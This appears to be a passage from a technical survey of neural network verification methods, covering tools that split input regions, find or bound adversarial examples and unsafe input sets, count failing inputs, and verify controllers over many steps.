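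No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend BaB-Attack to larger networks or other activation functions. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB for verification, which lets α,β-CROWN branch on smooth functions such as the sigmoid and on the multiplications inside vision transformers. A search over activation patterns would lose its main advantage on these functions. A sigmoid has no on and off states, and each half of a split sigmoid is still curved, so no finite number of splits makes the network linear. The last step could therefore no longer find the worst input with a single linear program.

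*Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) introduced Relax-and-Walk, a method for optimising a trained network's output that offers another way to search activation patterns, without a tree. It takes its starting points from the linear relaxation. From each one, it solves the linear program for the current pattern, steps just past the best input into the neighbouring region, and repeats until the result stops improving. On 50 digit images and a network with two layers of 500 neurons, it found an adversarial example in five cases where Gurobi found none within an hour. The experiment didn't include PGD, so some of those five may have been easy for an ordinary attack.

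On much larger networks, solving even one linear program per step takes a lot of computation. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu et al., 2025) compares the walking method with methods that take projected gradient steps, on networks of up to eight layers and 10,000 neurons per layer, with two hours per run. The gradient methods restart from a randomly changed version of the best input found so far. One of them also uses the activation pattern to estimate the distance to the next linear region, and lengthens steps that would cross too few regions.

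The walking method was clearly best only in three of the settings with the fewest layers and neurons. The gradient methods did better on larger networks, and the gradient method that used the activation pattern did best on the deepest. All the networks had random weights and the methods searched for the largest output, so the results may not carry over to trained classifiers. They suggest that, as networks grow, patterns may be more useful for setting the step size of an input search than as the search space.

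## Dividing the input region into safe, unsafe and undecided parts

One counterexample proves that a network can fail, but it doesn't show how much of the input box is affected. Some tools therefore split the box and give each smaller box its own verdict. When time runs out, the verdicts reached so far remain valid for the boxes they cover.

### Charon: attack, prove, split

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, presented Charon, an early tool that alternates attacks and proofs. It treats every box in the same way:

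1. Run PGD to find an input with as low a margin as possible. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and report a counterexample.
2. Choose a relaxation and try to prove the property for the whole box.
3. If the proof fails, cut the box in two and start again on each part.

Smaller boxes make both the attack and the proof easier.

When PGD fails to find a counterexample, Charon takes the best input PGD found and computes four numbers: the input's distance from the centre of the box, its margin, the size of the gradient there, and the average side length of the box. A learned policy uses these numbers to choose a relaxation and how to cut the box.

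The policy picks either intervals or zonotopes for the relaxation and decides how many of these shapes to track separately. Tracking more shapes gives tighter bounds but takes longer. The policy also picks which side of the box to cut, either the longest or the one with the most influence on the correct class's score, and places the cut at the centre of the box, at PGD's best input, or somewhere in between.

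Anderson and colleagues trained the policy on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network using Bayesian optimisation, which tries settings and uses the results to choose which to try next. Each setting's score was the total time it needed, with 1,400 seconds added for every problem it failed to solve within 700 seconds. They then used the policy on image classifiers without retraining it.

The paper illustrates the procedure on a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0.3 and 0.7. A zonotope is too loose to prove the property for the whole box, so Charon cuts the first input's range at 0.5. It proves the property on the left half but not the right, so it cuts the right half at 0.42 along the second input. It then proves the lower piece with intervals and the upper piece with a zonotope, which completes the proof with three boxes.

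### What δ-completeness guarantees

In this form, Charon may never stop. For example, if the margin is m(x) = |x| with x between −1 and 2, the only counterexample is x = 0. PGD starting at −0.9 with steps of 0.25 reaches −0.15 and then alternates between 0.10 and −0.15. Repeated halving never places a cut exactly at 0 either, so Charon could keep cutting the box around 0 forever.

Anderson and colleagues fixed this by accepting as a counterexample any input whose margin is at most δ, a small positive number. With δ = 0.01, PGD only has to find an input with a margin of 0.01 or less. Charon then always stops if each cut shrinks the box by at least some fixed factor and the relaxation's error shrinks in proportion to the box's size. Once a box is small enough, either the relaxation proves it safe or every margin in it is below δ, and PGD succeeds wherever it starts.

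This guarantee, called δ-completeness, means that Charon either proves the property or returns an input with a margin of at most δ. That input may not be a real counterexample. For example, if the margin were |x| + 0.005, the property would hold everywhere, but Charon could still return x = 0.002, where the margin is 0.007. A user should therefore check the sign of the margin at the returned input, because the property remains undecided if it is positive.

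### Charon's results

Anderson and colleagues tested Charon on 602 problems for seven image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time per problem. In every problem, the brighter pixels of an image could become even brighter. They compared Charon with Reluplex, AI2 and ReluVal. AI2 pushes zonotopes through the network without splitting the input box, and ReluVal splits the box according to a fixed rule.

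| Verifier | Problems Charon solved in comparison |
|---|---|
| AI2, one zonotope | 84.7% more |
| AI2, up to 64 zonotopes | 59.7% more |
| ReluVal | 2.6 times as many |
| Reluplex | 16.6 times as many |

AI2 cannot report violations, so it solved fewer problems than Charon partly because some of the properties were false. Anderson and colleagues had no access to the original AI2 program, so they wrote their own version. On problems that both tools solved, Charon was about six times as fast as AI2 when AI2 used 64 zonotopes, but only 12% faster when AI2 used one.

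The attack made a large difference on false properties. On the 585 problems that excluded the convolutional network, Charon found 123 violations, Reluplex found one and ReluVal found none. But Anderson and colleagues did not run PGD alone, so the first attack on the whole box, before any splitting, may have found some or all of the 123.

The evidence for the learned policy is weaker. On true properties, ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% of the problems that Charon solved, and Anderson and colleagues credit the policy for the difference. But the two tools also use different relaxations, so a fairer test would have run Charon with a fixed rule for choosing the relaxation and the cut.

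### VERAPAK's loop

Charon stops at its first counterexample. VERAPAK, a tool from Utah State University, can continue and collect many counterexamples from different parts of the box, which engineers can use to retrain the network. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, describe its main loop. VERAPAK keeps a queue of undecided boxes, which at first contains only the whole input box, and repeats these steps:

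1. Take a box from the queue.
2. If the box contains a counterexample from an earlier attack, cut it into cells. Send the cell with the counterexample to the verifier and return the other cells to the queue.
3. If the box contains no known counterexample, send all of it to the verifier.
4. If the verifier cannot decide, cut the box into cells, attack each new cell and return the cells to the queue.

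The loop ends when the queue is empty or time runs out.

VERAPAK usually cuts a box along its longest sides first, dividing each into d equal parts. Cutting M sides gives d^M cells. In the paper's example, the box is 10 wide and 8 high, and d is 4. VERAPAK first cuts the box into four strips 2.5 wide, then cuts each strip into four pieces 2 high, which makes 16 cells.

Suppose an earlier attack found a counterexample at (6, 3). VERAPAK sends the verifier the cell containing it, which spans 5 to 7.5 horizontally and 2 to 4 vertically. The verifier cannot prove this cell safe, because it contains a counterexample, so it can only add information by showing that every other input in the cell fails too. The other 15 cells, which cover 94% of the area, return to the queue and may still turn out to be safe.

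The loop began in a master's thesis, Smith's *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The program put cells with known counterexamples on a separate list instead of sending them to the verifier, and divided them further once it had no undecided cells left.

Smith's verifier tested every possible input in a cell, which is feasible because digital images allow only a limited number of values per pixel. It did not verify cells with more than about 10,000 inputs. A cell in which 14 pixels can each take two values has 16,384 inputs, so the verifier could only verify cells in which almost every pixel was fixed. Smith named the verifier as the main bottleneck, and VERAPAK now lets users plug in a different one.

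*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) ranks VERAPAK tenth of 11 tools. VERAPAK still used exhaustive testing as its verifier, entered only three of the 12 benchmarks and ran on a much weaker computer than most of the other tools. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well the loop would work with a modern verifier.

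### The randomised gradient-sign attack

VERAPAK needs an attack that runs fast enough to use on every new cell and finds varied counterexamples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is fast because it takes a single large step in the direction used by PGD. But it always moves along the same line from a given starting point, so repeating it from there finds few new counterexamples.

Smith's randomised version, RFGSM, lets some coordinates follow the gradient and moves the rest at random:

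x′ = x + ε ⊙ [M ⊙ sign(∇J(x)) + (1 − M) ⊙ R].

Here J is the training loss, which the attack tries to increase, and ε gives the step size for each coordinate. M contains a 1 for each coordinate that follows the gradient and a 0 for the others. R contains a random +1 or −1 for each coordinate, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In Smith's tests, the attack worked best when the coordinates with the largest gradients followed the gradient.

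In the two-neuron example with c = 1.5, suppose FGSM and RFGSM both start at (0.2, 0.1) and use a step of 0.6. Near this point, the margin depends only on x₁, so FGSM always moves to (0.8, 0.1). RFGSM makes the same change to x₁ but moves x₂ up or down at random, to (0.8, 0.7) or (0.8, −0.5). All three inputs are counterexamples with a margin of −0.1.

In Smith's five-minute runs, RFGSM found many more adversarial examples when it chose the coordinates by gradient than when it chose them at random. The counts were 1,077 and 70 on handwritten digits, and 98,989 and 12 on CIFAR-10 photographs.

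VERAPAK could find many counterexamples without classifying the whole box as safe or unsafe. The digit run with 1,077 adversarial examples still had 80,225 undecided boxes at the end. In another test, on CIFAR-10, cutting the longest sides first left no undecided boxes and 32,638 boxes with a known counterexample. That test let every pixel change by 0.4, which is enough to make many photographs unrecognisable if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Smith reported the number of boxes but not their volume, so the share of inputs that fail can't be calculated from these results.

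### What the termination proof covers

A verifier may return "unknown" for every box that touches the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, so a program that keeps splitting these boxes would never finish. Davis and colleagues proved that VERAPAK's loop ends. They modeled it in Dafny, a programming language that automatically checks proofs about programs. The model has about 400 lines, and Dafny checks it in 2 minutes and 8 seconds.

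The proof also shows that the cells cover the whole parent box and overlap only at their edges. If the program lost a cell, it could call a box safe without having checked all of it. In the model, the attack and the verifier can return any verdict at any time, so the proof covers the worst case, in which every answer is "unknown". The proof does not show that the verdicts are correct.

The termination argument gives each box a limited number of further cuts. If a side has width W and each cut divides it into d parts, the side can be cut at most

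K = ⌈log_d(W / 2⁻¹⁴⁹)⌉

times, because 2⁻¹⁴⁹ is the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. With W = 1 and d = 2, K is 149. An image with 784 pixels has 784 sides, so the limit is 784 × 149 = 116,816 cuts.

This limits how many cuts can follow one another from the original box to a single cell, but not the total number of cells. Halving every pixel's range just once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶, which is more than any computer could check, so a procedure that is guaranteed to terminate may still take too long to be practical.

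The model also uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK's Python code rounds. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart only near zero, and just above 1 they are 2⁻²³ apart. If the published cutting procedure halves the interval between 1 and the next number up, the midpoint rounds back to 1. Both halves then contain only 1, and neither contains the interval's upper end.

Davis and colleagues looked for differences between the model and the code by running the Python functions on 100,000 automatically generated boxes and checking the properties they had proved in Dafny. They found no violations. The checks allowed relative differences of one part in 10,000 to avoid false alarms from rounding. These checks would probably have caught a missing cell, but not a gap as small as the one near 1.

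### Two meanings of "unsafe"

Davis and colleagues use "unsafe" in two ways. They first call a box unsafe if it contains at least one counterexample. Later, they require any verifier that plugs into VERAPAK to return a confidence between 0 and 1 that the box is safe, where 0 means that every input in the box fails. The Dafny model gives both kinds of box the same label.

The choice of meaning can greatly change the reported unsafe volume. In the two-neuron example with c = 1.5, counterexamples make up 14% of the box. The table shows what a perfect verifier would report under each meaning.

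| Division of the box | Unsafe if one input fails | Unsafe only if every input fails |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 100% | 0% |
| 5 strips along x₁ | 40% | 0% |
| 10 strips along x₁ | 30% | 10% |
| 100 square cells | 22% | 10% |

If a tool labels a cell unsafe whenever it contains at least one failing input, the unsafe volume is too high because it includes the safe inputs in those cells. If every input in the cell must fail, the volume is too low because it leaves out the counterexamples in mixed cells. Finer cuts bring both figures closer to 14%. A result of "30% unsafe" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the tool used and how finely it cut the box.

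VERAPAK's rules for verifiers are stricter about the label "safe", which requires a confidence of exactly 1. Some newer methods provide slightly lower confidence. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier whose proofs hold with a confidence of at least 1 − 2mp, where m is the number of neurons and p is an error rate that the user sets. With 1,000 neurons and p set to one in a million, the confidence is at least 99.8%. VERAPAK would still count a box verified at that confidence as undecided.

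### Coverage by volume

A tool that uses the stricter meaning of "unsafe" can give guaranteed limits on how much of the box is safe. The safe boxes give a lower limit, and everything outside the unsafe boxes gives an upper limit. The gap between the limits is the size of the undecided part.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes such limits but weights each box by how likely its inputs are to occur. The method repeatedly takes the most likely undecided box, runs the network on random inputs from it, and uses the results to cut the box near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. CROWN then checks each new box.

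The method was tested on one property of nine ACAS Xu networks. For one network, it proved that the probability that an input is safe is between 92.3% and 97.2%, which leaves 4.9% undecided. Across all nine, the undecided share ranged from 1.5% to 7.6%, and each run took less than seven minutes. Although these networks have only five inputs, a version that always halved the longest side did not finish within two hours on any of them.

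The method stopped cutting boxes once their probability fell below one in 100,000. For the network with 4.9% undecided, at least 4,800 of these boxes must have remained. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided share ranged from 8% to 65%.

An incomplete division can still be useful. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides the inputs of a robot's controller into a certified part and the rest before deployment. While the robot runs, a safety program steps in only if the current input is outside the certified part and the proposed action is unsafe. How an unsafe box is defined doesn't matter for this use, because the program treats all uncertified inputs alike.

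For images, volume is a poor measure of coverage. Suppose a verifier proves a 784-pixel classifier safe for every change of up to 0.99ε per pixel, when the goal was to prove it safe up to ε. The proved box is only 1% narrower than the target box along each side, but it contains only 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the target's volume, or about 0.04%. Conversely, a tool could prove 99.9% of the volume safe without proving anything about changes smaller than 0.99ε.

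### Growth with the number of inputs

Cutting every side of the input region into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs and a billion for nine. Tools avoid much of this work by cutting only where a proof has failed, but in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit.

The number of neurons matters less. The three benchmarks that VERAPAK entered in 2022 illustrate the difference, using the sizes that Müller and colleagues list:

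| Benchmark | Neurons | Inputs | Cells after halving each side once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 128 to 512 | 4 to 8 | 16 to 256 |
| CIFAR-10 with bias fields | 45,000 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 to 1,500 | 784 | about 10²³⁶ |

The CIFAR-10 network has by far the most neurons, but its input box is much easier to divide than the digit networks' boxes. A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across an image, and the benchmark describes it with 16 numbers. Extra layers at the front of the network turn these numbers into a changed image, so a verifier can split 16 ranges instead of about 3,000. The proof covers only bias fields, and the network may still fail if pixels change independently.

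## Establishing that a whole region is adversarial

A region is fully adversarial, the stricter sense of unsafe, only if every input in it fails. Attacks alone cannot prove this, however many counterexamples they find, because a safe input may lie between them. Proving it requires an upper bound on the margin that is zero or negative throughout the region.

A verifier can compute this bound with its existing methods by bounding −m(x) from below instead of m(x). With three or more classes, an input fails if any wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, so different parts of a region may fail through different classes. The simplest approach is to prove that one particular wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one throughout the region, but this misses fully adversarial regions where different parts fail through different classes.

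The set of failing inputs, or unsafe set, usually has too complicated a shape to compute exactly. Tools instead compute an inner bound, which is a region where every input fails, and an outer bound, which is a region that contains every failing input. Any input outside the outer bound is therefore safe.

### Both bounds in the two-neuron example

With c = 1.5, the unsafe set covers 9/64 of the box, or about 14%. Most of it is the slab where x₁ ≥ 0.75. The rest is two small triangles that extend left from the slab to x₁ = 0.5, along the top and bottom edges of the box.

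An upper bound on the margin needs a lower line for each neuron, because both outputs are subtracted. Since ReLU(z) ≥ z for every z,

m(x) ≤ 1.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 1.5 − 2x₁.

The right-hand side is zero or negative wherever x₁ ≥ 0.75, so the whole slab is adversarial. The proof needs no splitting, and the slab makes up 8/9 of the unsafe area. The other lower line, ReLU(z) ≥ 0, can be used to prove that the triangles are adversarial too. Using it for the second neuron gives m(x) ≤ 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is zero or negative throughout the upper triangle. Using it for the first neuron gives a bound that does the same for the lower triangle.

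CROWN's lower bound already limits failures to x₁ ≥ −0.5, and the verifier can tighten this outer bound by repeating the calculation on the remaining inputs. If these satisfy x₁ ≥ a, the next pass raises the limit to 0.125 + 0.625a. Repeated passes move the limit from −0.5 to −0.19, 0.01 and 0.13, and it approaches 1/3 without passing it. To get past 1/3, the verifier has to split the box. Splitting it at x₂ = 0 and repeating the passes on each half moves the limit towards 0.5, where the unsafe set begins.

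| Region | Share of the box |
|---|---|
| Outer bound after one pass, x₁ ≥ −0.5 | 75% |
| Outer bound after many passes, x₁ ≥ 1/3 | 33% |
| Outer bound after a split and many passes, x₁ ≥ 0.5 | 25% |
| Unsafe set | 14.1% |
| Inner bound after one pass, x₁ ≥ 0.75 | 12.5% |

The inner bound is better than the 10% that a perfect verifier obtained from 100 square cells, because the edge of the linear bound can lie anywhere, not just on a grid line.

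### Shrinking a box around attack results

In a network with thousands of inputs, the hard part is knowing where to look for a fully adversarial region. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, used an attack to find out. Their tool, PARADE, works in three steps:

1. Run the attack many times and fit a box around the counterexamples that share one wrong class.
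2. Compute a linear lower bound on that class's lead over its closest rival. If the bound is never negative in the box, stop, because every input there gets the wrong class.
3. Otherwise, shrink the box until the worst shortfall is only a set fraction of what it was, then return to step 2.

PARADE shrinks the box gradually and removes the whole shortfall only when little of it remains. Removing it all at once would give a proved box immediately, but that box would often be smaller than necessary, because the linear bound computed for the larger box is usually looser than a new one computed for the smaller box.

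Suppose an attack on the two-neuron example finds counterexamples at (0.8, 0.1), (0.9, −0.5) and (0.55, 0.98). The smallest box around them has x₁ from 0.55 to 0.9 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.98. It also contains safe inputs, such as (0.55, 0), where the margin is 0.4. The upper bound on the margin, 1.5 − 2x₁, is at or below zero only when x₁ ≥ 0.75, so the box is shrunk to x₁ from 0.75 to 0.9, with the full range of x₂. Shrinking the box also removes the third counterexample, even though the attack found it.

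For changes to pixel brightness, PARADE chooses the new sides with a linear program that maximises the sum of their lengths. A few pixels may be fixed at a single value while most keep a wide range. Dimitrov and colleagues compared this with shrinking every side by the same amount. They took the first 100 test images for each of five networks and counted a region as found if it held more than 1,000 images. The table gives the number of regions found, with the median number of images per region in brackets. A target is a pair of an image and a wrong class for which the attack succeeded.

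| Network | Targets | Equal shrinking | PARADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 53 | 41 (10²⁴) | 53 (10¹²¹) |
| Digits, small convolutional | 32 | 31 (10³³⁹) | 32 (10⁴⁹⁴) |
| Digits, large convolutional | 29 | 15 (10⁹) | 28 (10¹³⁷) |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 44 | 28 (10³⁶⁰) | 44 (10⁴⁸⁶) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 36 | 26 (10³⁸⁰) | 36 (10⁵⁷³) |

PARADE took about two minutes to compute each region on the largest network, which has about 62,000 neurons. It began with equal shrinking on the fully connected and large convolutional digit networks because the first box was too loose for the method to converge.

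The sizes are less impressive than they sound because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. Letting about 1,900 of them take either of two levels already gives 10⁵⁷³ images. The attack searched within 0.008 of each original value. If brightness has 256 levels, this allows five levels per value, or about 10²¹⁴⁷ images in all. The proved region contains a tiny fraction of these images, and the method does not measure how much of the unsafe set lies outside the region.

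PARADE also handles rotation, scaling, shearing and similar changes, where the region has only three or four parameters. It found regions for 356 of 392 targets, compared with 33 for a method that cut the first box into more pieces without shrinking them. For one CIFAR-10 network, the median region held more than 10⁵⁹⁹ images and took about 23 minutes to prove adversarial.

### Discarding inputs that cannot fail

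Koller and colleagues approach the unsafe set from outside. Their zonotopes describe each input by a list of factors between −1 and 1, and describe the output by the same factors plus new ones for the relaxation errors. A condition on the output therefore becomes a condition on the input. In the two-neuron example, the input factors are x₁ and x₂ themselves, and the margin becomes

m(x) = 0.5 − x₁ − (e₁ + e₂)/2,

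where the errors e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. Even with both errors at 1, the margin can be zero or negative only if x₁ ≥ −0.5, the same limit that CROWN gives. The tool applies eight such passes to each new subproblem. If nothing remains, the subproblem is safe.

On the problems solved both with and without them, these passes cut the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652 on ACAS Xu, and from 4,402 to 1,529 on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Even with fewer subproblems, the average time rose on three benchmarks, with two, four and five inputs, where plain splitting was already effective. It nearly doubled on the benchmark with two inputs, from 18.7 to 36.1 seconds.

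Across eight benchmarks from the 2024 competition, the passes helped the tool find 155 more violations but complete only 13 more proofs. On one image benchmark, it found 128 violations instead of 54, while the number of proofs stayed at 18. The passes probably helped more with violations because the tool draws its candidate counterexamples from a set with many of the safe inputs already removed. The tool matched the best competition result on four of the eight benchmarks and fell short on the others, though it ran on a laptop and the competition tools ran on servers. The experiments measured speed and verdicts but not how closely the remaining set fits the unsafe inputs.

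Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, did measure the fit. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them, so the unsafe set is the preimage of the failing outputs. Their method, INVPROP, looks for the furthest that the preimage can extend in a chosen direction. To find how far left the unsafe set reaches in the two-neuron example, it would minimise x₁ over all failing inputs. At a failing input m(x) ≤ 0, so for any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

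x₁ ≥ x₁ + γ·m(x).

With γ = 1 and CROWN's lower bound for m(x), the right-hand side is at least −0.5. INVPROP adjusts γ and the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent to get the best limit. It also uses the output condition to tighten the limits on neurons inside the network, and repeats this because tightening one limit can help tighten the others. In one test, the repeated passes shrank the outer bound by four orders of magnitude.

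On a control problem with two inputs, INVPROP's outer bound had 1.46 times the volume of the preimage, compared with 4,021 times for the best earlier method. On a problem with six inputs, INVPROP's bound was about 2,600 times smaller than the earlier method's, based on the volumes in the paper's table, although the text gives 257 times. The outer bounds are guaranteed to contain the preimage, but the two-input ratios are estimates because Kotha and colleagues estimated the preimage's volume from a million random samples.

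The largest network tested with INVPROP, an object detector, has 8,112 inputs and 167,000 neurons. On this network, INVPROP was used only to help α,β-CROWN prove robustness, and it raised the number of proofs from 48 to 54 on the 116 harder problems. Its developers expect the method to work best with simple boxes when there are many inputs, since a more complicated shape needs bounds in too many directions.

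PREMAP2, which Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) presented in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, computes both inner and outer bounds. It keeps the linear inequalities instead of replacing them with boxes, and splits on neurons where the gap between the bound and the preimage is largest. By default, it stops when an inner bound covers 90% of the preimage, or when an outer bound has at most 110% of the preimage's volume. The regions are guaranteed, but PREMAP2 estimates these percentages by sampling.

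Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on control tasks and on images in which an attacker controls a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels (27 to 108 colour values). They bounded the set of patches that leave the classification correct, and an inner bound on this safe set gives an outer bound on the unsafe set. With a limit of ten minutes per case, PREMAP2 completed about three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems as its predecessor.

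### Counting unsafe inputs

Sometimes an engineer needs only the size of the unsafe set, for instance to choose the safer of two networks that both have counterexamples. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method that runs a complete verifier twice on each box. The first run looks for a failing input and the second for a safe one. If there is no failing input, the box adds nothing to the count of unsafe inputs. If there is no safe input, the whole box counts as unsafe. If both exist, the method halves the box and repeats. It treats the inputs as points on a fine grid, so the halving must end.

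The problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. In experiments on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, the exact count took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

CountingProVe, an approximate method from the same paper, samples failing inputs and cuts the box in two at their median along one side, so that each part holds about half of them. It keeps one part at random and repeats the process until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. It then doubles that count once for every cut.

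In the two-neuron example, the first cut could be at x₂ = 0. If CountingProVe keeps the upper half, the median of x₁ among the failing inputs in that half is 0.859. If it cuts there and keeps the right-hand part, every remaining input fails. That part makes up 3.5% of the original box, and multiplying by four gives 14.1%, the correct share of failing inputs.

A single estimate can be far too high if the cuts are imperfect. CountingProVe therefore reduces each estimate slightly, repeats the procedure 350 times and keeps the lowest result as a lower limit. The chance that this limit is too high is below 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%, however bad the cuts are. Running the same procedure on the safe inputs gives an upper limit. Marzari and colleagues state 99% confidence for the two limits together, but their argument covers each limit separately, so 98.4% is a safer figure.

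The resulting ranges were usually three to five percentage points wide. For one ACAS Xu network, four hours of computing put the unsafe share between 2.35% and 5.22%. CountingProVe also worked with ten inputs, in five hours, but it gives only the share of unsafe inputs, not their location.

### Boxes that are almost entirely adversarial

A tool can locate them faster if it accepts a small error. RF-ProVe, from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, trains many small decision trees on random inputs labelled by the network. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe considers those in which every training example has the wanted output. It then tests a box on n new random inputs, where

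n = ln(δ)/ln(R).

If all n sampled inputs have the wanted output, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a fraction R of the box does. For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, this takes 1,379 inputs, regardless of the number of dimensions. The confidence applies to each box separately, so the chance that at least one of several hundred boxes is below R may be higher than δ.

A region can pass this test without being fully adversarial. In the two-neuron example, the box with x₁ from 0.7499 to 1 contains a thin strip of safe inputs, about 0.03% of its volume, but the box would still pass about two times in three.

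The safe inputs can also cluster near the original image, where they matter most. Dimitrov and colleagues examined 24 regions produced by an earlier sampling method, where an average of 95.5% of the images sampled from each region failed. They looked at the corner of each region nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. Fewer than half of the images failed in 14 of the 24 corners, and none failed in nine of those 14. The regions had three parameters, so each corner took up only 0.1% of its region's volume. A region could therefore meet RF-ProVe's 99.5% threshold and still contain a safe corner of that size.

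RF-ProVe gains speed and simplicity. On a flight-formation task called Dubins Rejoin, it covered 90.1% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, with an error of 0.3%. PREMAP, the sound predecessor of PREMAP2, covered 78.7% with 1,002 regions in 656 seconds. Without the extra test, RF-ProVe's error on this task was 3.4%.

The methods differ both in what they guarantee and in how many inputs they have handled:

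| Method | Result | Strength of the result | Inputs in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARADE | Inner bound | Guaranteed | 784 and 3,072 pixel values, or 3 to 4 parameters |
| Koller and colleagues | Outer bound | Guaranteed | From 2 inputs to whole images |
| INVPROP | Outer bound | Guaranteed | 2 and 6, or 8,112 for robustness proofs only |
| PREMAP2 | Inner or outer bound | Guaranteed region, sampled volume | Small control tasks, patches of 27 to 108 values |
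| Exact count | Unsafe share | Guaranteed | 2, with timeouts at 5 and 10 |
| CountingProVe | Range for the unsafe share | Probabilistic | 2, 5 and 10 |
| RF-ProVe | Boxes with few wrong inputs | Probabilistic | Small control tasks |

PARADE can work with whole images because it needs only one box inside the unsafe set. Counting the unsafe inputs or covering most of them requires handling the set's entire boundary, and no method in the table has done this for whole images. Marzari and colleagues left images out of their RF-ProVe experiments, partly because a box of pixel values is hard to interpret and partly because the competing methods already struggled with Dubins Rejoin.

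### Using regions in place of single counterexamples

A fully adversarial region can produce a stronger attack. Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common classification. A counterexample close to safe inputs often stops fooling the classifier once noise is added. Dimitrov and colleagues used the middle of each PARADE region as the attack and measured how far around it the smoothed classifier kept giving the wrong answer. On average, this distance was two to six times as large as for the individual counterexamples PARADE had used to build the regions.

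Unsafe regions can also supply training data. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to mark the states from which a controller stays safe. An earlier method trained such networks by counterexample-guided repair, using PGD to find counterexamples and a complete verifier for the final proof. The 2026 paper replaces PGD with boxes from randomised decision trees, similar to RF-ProVe's, and draws many counterexamples from each box. Impure boxes do little harm because the program checks every sampled state before using it and the complete verifier still has to prove the final network correct.

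The five tasks had between two and six inputs. On the robot arm, which had six, the proved region covered 70% of the truly safe states, compared with 49% when PGD supplied the counterexamples, and the total time fell from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. Each figure is an average over only three training runs. A version that drew states uniformly from the whole input space never produced a proof on the robot arm, so the boxes contributed to the result.

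When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the boxes cut the total time by about three quarters but did not enlarge the proved region, which covered 45% of the safe states compared with 46% for PGD. Clement and colleagues think coverage did not improve because the unsafe set has a curved boundary, which axis-aligned boxes fit poorly. They suggest replacing them with zonotopes, tilted boxes or general polyhedra.

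## Policies and controllers that act over many steps

A controller acts repeatedly, whereas most of the networks discussed so far give one answer to one input. It reads the state of a system, chooses an action, and reads the new state that the action helped produce. In reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, researchers call the controller a policy. For a controller, the region to check is a set of starting states, and a counterexample is a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) that starts in this set and reaches an unsafe state.

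### Why single steps are not enough

A single-input verifier can check one decision, for example that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead never chooses "forward", whatever the sensor noise. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail because small errors add up. The decisive mistake may also come long before the failure. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car already moving too fast for braking to prevent a collision.

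A trajectory still has a margin, such as its smallest distance from any unsafe state. If nothing in the system is random, this margin depends only on the starting state, and an attack can search over starting states as it would over images. If disturbances can occur, the attack has to search over those too. With two state variables and one disturbance at each of 200 steps, it searches over 202 numbers.

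Lower bounds are harder because a verifier's errors grow from step to step. Suppose the state has two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and every step rotates it by 45 degrees around the origin. After eight steps, the set of possible states is back where it began. A verifier that draws a new upright box around the rotated previous box at each step makes the box √2 times wider each time, so its final box is 16 times too wide. The verifier can't rule out a collision with an obstacle 10 units from the origin, although no state is ever more than 1.42 units from it.

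*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this error by joining a copy of the controller for each step, and bounds on the system's motion, into one large graph. It then propagates linear bounds through all the steps at once, which would give the exact answer for the rotation. Its tool, CLIPPER, can split neurons, as in ordinary branch and bound, or split a state's range partway through the trajectory. On 12 benchmark problems from a 2025 competition, CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties and was inconclusive on the other two.

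More computing time may not settle an inconclusive case. Kresse and colleagues note that no algorithm can compute the reachable states exactly for every hybrid system (one that combines continuous motion with sudden switches). Branch and bound on a ReLU network always finishes in principle, but that guarantee does not extend to controllers in general.

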